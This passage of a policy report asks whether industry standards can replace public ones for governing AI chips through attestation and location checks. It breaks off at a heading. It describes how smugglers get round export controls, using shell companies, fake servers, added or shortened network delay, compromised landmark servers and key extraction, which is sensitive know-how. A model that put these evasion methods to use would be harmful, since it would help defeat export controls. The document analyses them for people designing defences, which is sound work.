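# Whether private industry standards can substitute for public standards in AI hardware governance

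## How AI chips can be governed, and who writes the standards

AI hardware governance means controlling artificial intelligence through the computer chips it runs on. These are data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. Governments already restrict where chipmakers may sell them. Researchers have also proposed that each chip supply evidence of what it is, roughly where it is, and which firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) it has loaded.

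Evidence of this kind is of little use unless the people supplying it and the people checking it agree on what counts. They need a standard, which is a written specification of how a product or process must perform, be built or be tested. In this case it must specify what message the chip sends, who holds the keys, how to run the test and which result is a pass. A public standard is one that a government writes, or adopts and gives legal effect. Companies or non-governmental bodies write and maintain private standards, which have no legal force of their own. Chipmakers have already written much of what the checks on AI chips depend on, and regulators could simply rely on their work. Whether that would be good enough depends partly on law and partly on what can be proved using the chips.

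### Why governments attach rules to chips

Algorithms and datasets can be copied and sent anywhere, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base the case for hardware governance on this difference and on the supply chain's reliance on a few firms, with Nvidia designing the chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricating them, and ASML of the Netherlands, among others, making the manufacturing machines. They also note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other users of electronics unaffected.

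Regulators can also measure the computation that chips perform. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a measurable but rough proxy for the resulting model's capabilities, and that large runs need buildings that use a great deal of power.

These advantages may not last. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will not stay so concentrated, while the more ambitious on-chip controls need years of research and then years more to spread through the world's data centres. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that as chips and algorithms improve, a developer needs less hardware each year to reach a given dangerous capability. A control meant to block that capability therefore has to cover more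 and more hardware.

Chip rules today are used mainly for export control. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened them since. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the restrictions, but has difficulty enforcing them once chips have been sold. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Creating a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most, while exposing one can take investigators years.

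Sending inspectors helps, up to a point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which inspectors were shown non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. A secret key inside a working chip is much harder to copy than a sticker, which is much of the appeal of querying the chip directly.

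Chipmakers have their own reason to want such evidence. Officials can't tell where exported chips end up, so they apply export controls to honest buyers and smugglers alike. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could spare third countries from new restrictions and keep those markets open, but they doubt that governments would roll back existing controls without extremely high confidence.

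### How a chip proves its identity

The basic technique is remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and firmware state to a distant computer with a signed message. *RFC 9334* supplies the usual vocabulary. The RFC Editor publishes it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The device being checked is the attester, and it sends evidence to a verifier. The verifier appraises the evidence and passes a result to the relying party, the person or system that decides whether to trust the device. In export control, the relying party might be BIS or an exporter acting for it.

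Nvidia built attestation into its H100 chip for cloud customers who want to keep data secret from whoever runs the machine. Much of the design is proprietary, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic.

- **Identity key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change it afterwards. A matching certificate, which traces back through a chain of signatures to Nvidia's own root certificate, identifies the key's owner as a genuine Nvidia GPU.
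- **Measured firmware.** As the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware: a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip mixes its fused secret with specific firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.
- **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a number it uses only once. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains the need for it: without a fresh number, an attacker could record a good answer, corrupt the system and then play the recording back.
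- **Signed reply.** The chip returns a report of 64 measurement records, together with data identifying its driver and firmware versions, and signs it with the attestation key.
- **Verification.** The verifier checks the certificates, asks an Nvidia service whether any has lost its validity, and checks the signature on the report. It then fetches the reference values, a list of known-good measurements, and compares them with the chip's. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in its expected state.

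A pass shows that a genuine chip with recognised firmware has just responded, but not which country the chip is in. The check also suits its original purpose better than this new one. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. That omission is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a nosy data-centre operator, but a smuggler owns the chip, can keep it for years, and may be willing to ruin a few chips to learn how to break the rest.

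### How a chip shows where it is

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres. Walls often block the signal, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, and the signal is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a demonstration in which researchers spoofed GPS for about $200. The report favours measuring delay instead.

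A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and no message through fibre can go faster. The reply has to cover the distance twice, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 ms, the message spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much nearer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and every delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

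IAPS gives an example that uses real network timings. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the possible radius grows to 4,848 km, an area that includes Japan and much of China. The chip could then be in either country, so someone has to investigate.

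Delay-based methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the placement of landmarks, according to IAPS. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a location protocol built to tolerate dishonest participants, reports accuracy within 100 km over a large fraction of the area it covered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approach as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

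*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives the most concrete figures for locating AI chips, based on tests of rented GPUs. In the first attempt, 30 reference points responded, but the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay then used RIPE Atlas, a public network of internet probes. After they excluded one probe with an impossible timing, 168 others placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For an older V100, the figure was 270 km, because the nearest usable probe was farther away. These are good results, but they cover only a couple of sites, and there was no sign that the hosts were trying to cheat. They show that precision depends mostly on having a reference point nearby.

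Each added landmark raises the cost, and published estimates differ widely. IAPS estimated that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It expected several dozen landmarks at most, each costing a tentative $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty landmark servers would therefore cost between $100,000 and $325,000 a year after installation. Avellar and Grunewald attribute much higher figures to the same IAPS work, with under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. Even at IAPS's highest running cost, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 servers a year, so either the two estimates describe different networks or the larger one includes costs that the smaller leaves out. Both sums are small compared with a large chipmaker's profits, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

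Cheating is a more serious problem. A chip's owner can easily add delay, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. If a chip must answer fast enough to rule out a restricted country, a late answer fails the check, so the owner gains nothing by adding delay. Added delay does more harm when the verifier wants to pinpoint the chip's location. IAPS cites earlier work in which attackers moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time.

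Owners can also try to make replies faster by leasing a private fibre line, which IAPS prices at perhaps $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland. Such a line defeats a test calibrated to the slower public internet, but not one that assumes signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, the approximate speed of light in any fibre. Radio or laser links through the air could beat that limit. The verifier can guard against them by assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, but a 10 ms round trip then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km, rather than 1,000. IAPS's trials with real timings suggested that chips located where their owners say they are might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

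Location checks can also be attacked without tampering with the clock. An intruder who takes over the landmarks can report false timings, and control of a third of them can shift the estimated location by about 700 km, according to research that IAPS cites. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access, such as the owner, might extract the key from the chip. A computer in an approved country could then use the key to impersonate the chip while the chip itself ran elsewhere. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and report up to 100% re-identification, though only in small-scale tests.

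Even a sound location check leaves much undetected. Avellar and Grunewald stress that it starts only when a chip is installed and online, so it misses diversion in transit or from a warehouse. It can't distinguish a smuggled chip from an unplugged one, since neither replies. It also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so a GPU in Kuala Lumpur passes even if its user is logged in from Beijing.

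### What a standard has to settle

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the location check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. But a demonstration on one firm's chips can depend on choices that nobody else has agreed to. To compare results across chipmakers and countries, a regulator needs those choices written down.

The message format is the least contentious. A verifier must be able to read the report from any chip it examines, but it can't always do so now. In the experiments for *EnclaveX* (2026), the open-source verifier Trustee did not fully support the measurements in the report from Nvidia's H200. A regulator checking chips from several makers would face this problem with each maker and each new model.

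Key custody is harder to settle because it concerns how much to trust the manufacturer. A standard might specify who generates the identity key, whether any copy remains outside the chip, and how much physical attack the chip must withstand before the key can be extracted. Without these details, "signed by the chip" could mean very different things in different products.

The result also depends on the test method. IAPS used average ping times in its Japanese example, whereas Alpay and Alpay used the minimum they measured from each point. The minimum gives a smaller circle, so two competent testers could disagree about whether the same chip might be across a border. They could also assume different speeds or treat the oddities of real networks differently. According to IAPS, for example, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava,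 which is about nine times as far away.

Choosing the pass mark turns a technical judgement into policy. IAPS's 933 km circle around Osaka excludes China but includes part of North Korea. IAPS discounts the possibility that a chip is there, because one on North Korea's poor connections would be most unlikely to answer so fast. That judgement is sensible, but an export control authority may want to make it for itself. Attestation raises the same issue. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the output of the company's verifier, lists separate true-or-false and success-or-fail fields, such as whether the nonce and the measurements match. Someone has to choose which of these fields a chip may fail and still count as compliant, and which firmware versions go on the approved list.

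### Four kinds of standard-setter

**A single vendor** can set a standard by controlling a product that everyone uses. Nvidia's attestation service is the clearest example in AI hardware, because Nvidia makes the chip and in effect also decides what counts as a healthy one. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services, all run by Nvidia, that judge the chip's evidence, supply the "golden" reference values, and report whether the certificates behind those values are still valid. Customers can run a verifier on their own machines, but the reference values still come from Nvidia. Nvidia's introduction to the service says the company generates them along with its drivers and firmware. Even Intel, a rival, relies on these values. It offers its own service for checking the processor side of a confidential machine, but its documentation shows Nvidia's service verifying the GPU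 against values that Nvidia stores.

**A consortium** shares control of a standard among its members. The H100 sets up its protected connection with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which specifies how hardware components identify themselves and exchange keys. The DMTF, an association of hardware and software companies, publishes SPDM. Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust (the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key), also comes from a group of companies. A firm that dislikes a consortium's standard can join and argue for changes, which it can't do with a rival's product. Regulators and ordinary chip users mostly don't take part.

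**An accredited consensus body** has official recognition and works under open procedures, usually with rights of appeal. ETSI, which the European Union recognises as a standards organisation, published the specification for the IMEI, the identity number in every mobile phone. When a phone registers with a network, the operator can check its IMEI against a list of stolen handsets and refuse service. IAPS treats the IMEI as a precedent for chips. The IETF also works in the open and by consensus, though without government accreditation, and it is drafting a common format for reference values. The abstract in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* allows for manufacturers, distributors or device owners to supply the values. According to *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, Nvidia has adopted a version of this draft for its networking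 equipment but keeps the files on its own service, so one company can still control everything that goes into an open, shared format.

**A government** can write the specification itself. In 1994, the US Commerce Department adopted as a federal standard the design of the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the National Security Agency. The chip had a back door that let officials read private data, and CNAS cites it as an example of a bad hardware mechanism. Governments can also be far less prescriptive. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification on exported AI chips by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", but it leaves open who would set the test method and the pass mark.

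## What replacing a public standard would require

If Congress doesn't set the test method and pass mark for location checks, someone in industry probably will, and regulators may be tempted to do nothing further. But a public standard does more than provide a text, so whether an industry standard could replace it also depends on those other functions.

### Six tasks

A specification changes nothing by itself. People follow a public standard because of the institutions around it, whose work divides into six tasks. For a rule that exported AI chips must prove their location, the tasks would be:

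1. Write the requirement: decide which chips must answer, how quickly, and how well each must protect its secret key.
2. Check conformity: test whether a given model of chip meets the requirement. This is separate from the verifier's routine queries. A laboratory might spend weeks attacking one sample, while the verifier contacts every chip in service.
3. Compel adoption: make chipmakers build the function and owners leave it switched on, including owners who would rather not.
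4. Punish breach: fine the offender, or stop further sales to it.
5. Revise the text: change the requirement when someone finds a way to fake the reply, and decide how long older chips may stay in use.
6. Answer to those affected: let chip buyers, rival makers and the public read the rule and object to it, and give them reasons.

A private standard fully substitutes for a public one only if private bodies do all six. If they do fewer, the standard may still be useful in another role. It is an input if a government takes the text and does the remaining work, a stopgap if it serves until a public standard arrives, and a complement if it covers something a public standard does not.

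This definition concerns who does each task and doesn't set a high bar for how well, since governments also test badly, revise slowly and let breaches go unpunished. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private AI standards as a "second-best" option and warn against the "nirvana" fallacy, the economist Harold Demsetz's term for rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. That warning is fair, but somebody still has to do all six tasks, even if a private scheme does them imperfectly.

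Companies can sometimes compel others to follow a standard. Payment-card companies enforce a security standard through contracts, and Microsoft made the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that a consortium specified, a condition of installing Windows 11. Most private standards have no comparable means of enforcement. According to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, firms adopt interconnection standards with little prompting because products that work together reach more buyers, but standards that protect outsiders from harm usually need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure.

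The format of an attestation report is an interconnection standard, since chipmakers and their customers both gain when any verifier can read it. Location verification, by contrast, mainly protects outsiders, while the chip's owner bears the inconvenience and a smuggler has a strong reason to avoid it. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that weak incentives had kept uptake of international AI standards low. Their case study was fairness in language models, so it applies to chips only by analogy, but the incentives look worse for chips. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is optional, so the people an export rule most needs to reach can choose not to use it.

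### FIPS 140: private laboratories, public certificates

A location check depends on how well the chip protects its key, and the United States already has a public standard for such protection. Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. It has four security levels in each of 11 areas, for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location, such as one a smuggler controls.

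The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, maintains FIPS 140. The government used to publish the standard's full text itself. A working group of officials and companies developed the 1994 version, and a revision followed in 2001. FIPS 140-3, which took effect in 2019, contains far fewer requirements of its own. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, it refers users to ISO/IEC 19790, a standard from two international non-governmental bodies, and to a companion standard on testing. NIST publishes changes to those texts and can replace entire annexes, including the list of approved security functions.

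NIST kept some control when it based FIPS 140-3 on international standards. It explained in its 2019 Federal Register notice that the international text had grown out of earlier versions of FIPS 140, and that NIST had helped draft it. One commenter feared that the United States would have to accept whatever ISO/IEC wrote next. NIST answered that it would refer to one specific version, and that if later changes fell short it could adopt a different standard or write its own. ISO/IEC published new editions in 2025, as the testing laboratory atsec reported in *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*, but FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 and 2017 editions.

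A vendor takes its cryptographic module for testing to an independent private laboratory accredited by a NIST programme. The laboratory sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run together, and officials there review them before issuing a certificate.

Federal agencies have to buy certified encryption modules, because the rules in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treat data encrypted without a certificate as plain text. If officials revoke a module's certificate, agencies must stop using the module. Losing government customers hurts some vendors badly but barely affects others. A location rule for exported chips would have to bind private buyers abroad, so purchasing rules wouldn't be enough, and BIS would need something like a licence condition.

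Public control has also been slow. NIST reviewed the 2001 version after five years, but the participants did not agree on a way forward until ISO/IEC revised its standard in 2012, and the replacement came out in 2019. Certification takes time as well. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. Certificates under the old version were due to become invalid for new systems after 21 September. A cloud company whose new module was still awaiting certification could switch to a certified one, or run an outdated or uncertified module and record it as an open vulnerability. A similar queue would be awkward for AI chip makers, who replace their chips every year or two.

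FIPS 140 draws on a private text. Private laboratories do much of the checking, but the government chooses the text, changes it, requires agencies to follow it and can drop it.

### Harmonised standards: private text, public effect

The European Union relies more heavily on private drafters. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places broadly worded duties on providers of high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check each finished standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, submit a reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume their systems meet the legal requirements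 it covers. The standard remains formally voluntary because a company may prove compliance in another way, but few will want to do so without the presumption.

The Commission can refuse to approve a bad standard, but that power doesn't help when a standard is late. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the high-risk provisions were to apply two or three years after August 2024. Work on the standards was not keeping pace with that schedule. Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that existing international work did not cover.

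In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. A draft normally goes through an Enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a Formal Vote. Under the shortcut, a draft that receives a positive Enquiry skips the vote, and the drafters address the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that critics complained the shortcut and a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus. Even with the shortcut, publication was not due until the last quarter of 2026. CMS added that calls to "stop the clock" on the Act might grow if the standards were delayed further.

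In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) approved an amendment to the EU AI Act that postponed its high-risk duties. Duties due in August 2026 now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those due in August 2027 begin on 2 August 2028, a year late (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that one key standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, only three weeks before the original deadline, and becomes applicable on 14 October.

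The drafters have also been hard to hold to account. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive AI standard-setting is. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub writes that anyone who wanted a clear picture of the work needed "insider access to committee meetings" or had to piece it together from minutes and draft programmes.

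Harmonised standards are also an input, because the AI Act sets the duties and public authorities enforce them. When agreement on a new version of NIST's FIPS 140 took years, laboratories kept testing against the old one. But the EU had no earlier standards to fall back on for the AI Act, so a private committee's delay became a reason to postpone the law. A chip law that depended on an unfinished industry test method would have the same weakness.

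### The American preference for consensus standards

Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* would limit the freedom of a US agency regulating AI chips to write its own standard. It requires federal agencies to use technical standards that "voluntary consensus standards bodies" have developed or adopted, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical". The head of an agency that relies on either exception must send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

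The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) turns this into rules. Agencies must prefer voluntary consensus standards to "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use. The rules cover executive departments and their bureaus, so they apply to BIS. They remain in use. For example, the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) provides templates for the annual reports that its offices submit.

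To count as a voluntary consensus body, an organisation needs a process with five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making".
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice and time to review drafts, and resolves conflicting views fairly.
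- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

If the standard includes patented technology, the body also needs a policy that requires patent holders to license it on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

A single-vendor standard fails this test, however good its engineering. Rivals and chip owners have no vote on Nvidia's reference values, so one interest dominates by design, and no group exists whose agreement could count as consensus. An owner who thinks a value is wrong can complain to Nvidia but can't appeal to an impartial body.

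A large market share doesn't make one company's standard an adequate replacement for a public one. Mueller and Yoo treat CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, as a de facto standard created by one firm, but they base their case for private governance on open processes with many kinds of participants. Their argument therefore doesn't support a standard that Nvidia writes alone. A consortium's standard might qualify, depending on its rules. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and other barriers keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public.

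A vendor's standard that doesn't meet the definition of a consensus standard gets no legal preference, but agencies may still use it. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB asks agencies to consider other standards that meet their needs and are "widely utilized in the marketplace" before they turn to a government-unique one. A dominant chipmaker's specification fits that description rather well. OMB also defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover a consensus standard that is inefficient or less useful than another. The statute also covers standards that a consensus body adopts but did not develop, so Nvidia could submit its specification to such a body, though it would then have to let others amend it.

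An agency keeps the authority to decide how much protection the public needs and how much risk is acceptable, whichever standard it uses. OMB expects methods of measurement and testing to need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective judgements. It also prefers performance standards, which specify the required result but not how to achieve it. BIS could therefore require that the area where a chip could be exclude certain countries, adopt industry's timing method, and set the pass mark itself.

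### When private text becomes law

Agencies usually adopt a private standard by naming the document and edition in a regulation rather than copying the text. Compliance with the standard then becomes a legal duty. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Roberts and Ziosi note that it spares regulators from recreating complex specifications. However, the standards body usually keeps the copyright and may charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them.

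US law requires that incorporated material be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. When the Office of Management and Budget revised its Circular, some commenters wanted every incorporated standard free online. Others defended the existing law, noting that many standards bodies already posted free read-only copies. OMB left the definition of "reasonably available" to the Office of the Federal Register, which in 2014 had told agencies to summarise incorporated material and explain how the public could obtain it. OMB asks agencies to weigh the cost of copies, the availability of free read-only access while a proposed rule is open for comment, and the need for public scrutiny. It adds that the absence of one or more of these factors is not, by itself, a reason to reject a standard.

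The text of FIPS 140 used to be free, but now it is paid. Each user needs an individual copy, although NIST offers a limited number on request. According to the Federal Register notice, seven of the 17 parties that commented on using the ISO/IEC standard worried about access for researchers, academics and small organisations. Limited access could weaken a hardware security standard, because outside researchers find many of the flaws in chips and can't judge a claim of conformity to a document they haven't read.

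Courts have since moved towards public access to standards. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a US federal appeals court held that a non-profit's free posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones in dispute. Neither ruling requires a chipmaker to publish the internal design details that an attestation check may depend on.

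Incorporation also slows revision. OMB tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner if safety or technology requires it. That schedule may be tolerable for a rule about how well a chip must protect its key, but it would be too slow for the list of approved firmware, which has to keep up with new releases. A regulator could put the requirement into law and leave the list outside it, but whoever maintained the list could then change which chips pass without any change to the law.

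## What chipmakers have already standardised

Chipmakers have standardised most of the steps a chip takes to prove its identity, but very little about how it proves its location. The identity standards come mainly from consortia that include competitors. Nvidia already maintains a list of approved firmware for its own GPUs. The most developed private scheme for location is a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced as a convenience for data-centre managers and has since made compulsory for some customers abroad.

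### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Everything a chip reports about itself depends on its root of trust, the part that holds its secret key. Until recently, each company designed its own. According to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an association of data-centre operators and equipment makers that share hardware designs, the security of these parts was inconsistent, and manufacturers added components to the motherboard to compensate. In October 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published through OCP a common design called Caliptra, which any company can build into its own chips.

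The four companies released the source code for Caliptra's circuit as well as a written specification, and engineers can produce a physical layout from that code. A chipmaker can place the finished block inside a processor, a GPU or a storage drive, where it checks the firmware at start-up and supplies signed evidence of the chip's configuration. *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* (Shah, 2022) reported that the design was free to license and that OCP would maintain it with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The design also included defences against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Those defences would also help against a smuggler who has physical possession of the chip.

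Because Caliptra's circuit design is public, outside researchers can look for flaws in it directly, whereas Gu and colleagues had to piece together Nvidia's proprietary H100 design from patents and intercepted traffic. Industry wrote Caliptra to secure cloud servers, but it could also become part of a much more intrusive system of control. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a "guarantee processor", a second chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor all the instructions and data passing to and from an AI chip. They recommend building it on Caliptra or on OpenTitan, another open design.

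Caliptra's first release, version 0.5, was an early specification that engineers could try out on reprogrammable chips. Shah noted that it did not address quantum computers, which may one day break common encryption methods. The second major version, announced in October 2024, added circuits for signatures meant to withstand quantum attacks. But a new version helps only chips not yet manufactured. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced. A regulator that adopted Caliptra would therefore have to name a version and decide how long chips with older versions could stay in service.

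A company's membership of the group doesn't show which of its products contain Caliptra. At the launch, Microsoft and Google executives did not tell Shah whether or when they would use it in their cloud services. Nvidia was a founder, but its H100, released the same year, relies on Nvidia's own root of trust. Each company decides product by product which root of trust to use, so an export authority would have to establish what each chip model contains.

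A large company can't always get other companies to adopt its security design. Shah gives the example of Pluton, a Microsoft security chip that can be used for attestation, which most of the PC industry declined to adopt. Caliptra has a better chance because its backers include server chip makers and some of the biggest buyers of those chips.

### Common messages and formats

A root of trust is useful to others only if they can query it. SPDM, the DMTF protocol that the H100 uses, specifies how one component queries another. The two components first select a protocol version and cryptographic methods, then exchange the certificates, challenge and signed measurements that attestation requires.

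Because DMTF standardises the format of SPDM messages, the same server software can query a GPU from one maker and a network card from another. SPDM doesn't specify which measurements are acceptable, and it doesn't include a way to test a device's location.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the consortium behind the Trusted Platform Module, has standardised two further pieces. Its Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) covers how a device derives a key from its secret and its firmware measurements, much as the H100 does. TCG also publishes a format for reference integrity manifests, the signed files that contain a manufacturer's reference values.

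Finally, the IETF has defined the Entity Attestation Token, a signed set of claims about a device, which a verifier can use to send its findings to whoever asked for them.

Nvidia uses all of these except Caliptra in its GPU attestation. The GPU's report is an SPDM measurement message, the reference values come in TCG's manifest format, and Nvidia's service returns its result as an IETF token. A rival or a regulator could therefore write software that reads every message in the exchange. But Nvidia still issues the certificates and decides what the reference values are.

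All three bodies publish their specifications, but they differ in who can write them. DMTF and TCG are membership organisations made up mostly of technology companies, while anyone can join an IETF working group. Companies follow these specifications because compatible equipment is easier to sell, which is the commercial reason Roberts and Ziosi identified.

### Outside security reviews

A valid signature shows that a chip is running a known version of its firmware, but that version may still have many security flaws. To address this, OCP launched a review programme called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) in October 2023. Large cloud companies had each been reviewing the same devices, so vendors had to open their source code to one customer after another.

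Under S.A.F.E., a vendor hires a security firm from OCP's approved list and gives it the firmware's source code. The firm reviews the code within a scope that OCP defines, and the vendor can fix flaws before the firm reports. The source code stays private, but OCP publishes a short report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities that remain. A buyer can compare that hash with the one the device sends during attestation. If they match, the device is running the code that the firm reviewed.

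This resembles the private laboratory testing under FIPS 140, but without the government officials who review the results and issue certificates. The vendor chooses and pays the reviewer, and buyers decide whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. A cloud company that buys thousands of devices can make a review a condition of purchase, and it has more reason to do so than a buyer of smuggled chips because its own servers are at risk. Reading firmware also can't replace having a laboratory try to extract the key from the chip, which is the attack that most threatens a location check.

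### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence applies attestation to whole data centres. The company offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs, and most of its functions are ordinary maintenance: it finds chips that are overheating, failing or sitting idle. In return Nvidia collects anonymous data on faults across its customers' machines, which it plans to use to predict failures. Nvidia describes the integrity check as follows:

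1. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent can read data from the server but can't change its settings.
2. The agent asks each GPU for measurements of its current state.
3. Keys on the GPU sign the measurements, and their certificates trace back to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. The agent sends this evidence over a secure channel to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
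5. The service compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware.
6. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard and can download in a report. The check runs daily or on demand.

The agent is the open part of this system. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. Customers can also save sample output on their own machines to see what data the agent would send. However, Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, lists a monitoring package labelled "proprietary" among the software that the agent needs. From the fifth step onwards everything happens on Nvidia's service, so customers can learn from the agent's code what data Nvidia receives but not how Nvidia will judge it.

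The daily pass or fail result covers the GPU's authenticity and configuration, not its location. Nvidia's dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia defines as nodes enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. That wording suggests the customer supplies the location on enrolment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a more demanding method, in which software estimates where chips are from GPU data and network delays. But Nvidia's technical account mentions no landmark servers, timing method or margin of error. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the service could distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in southern China.

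The details also matter because the agent runs on a computer that the chip's owner controls. The owner can't forge the chip's signature without its key, but may be able to alter information the chip doesn't sign, such as a location entered at enrolment. A public standard for location checks would have to specify which parts of the report the chip must sign.

### Which chips it covers

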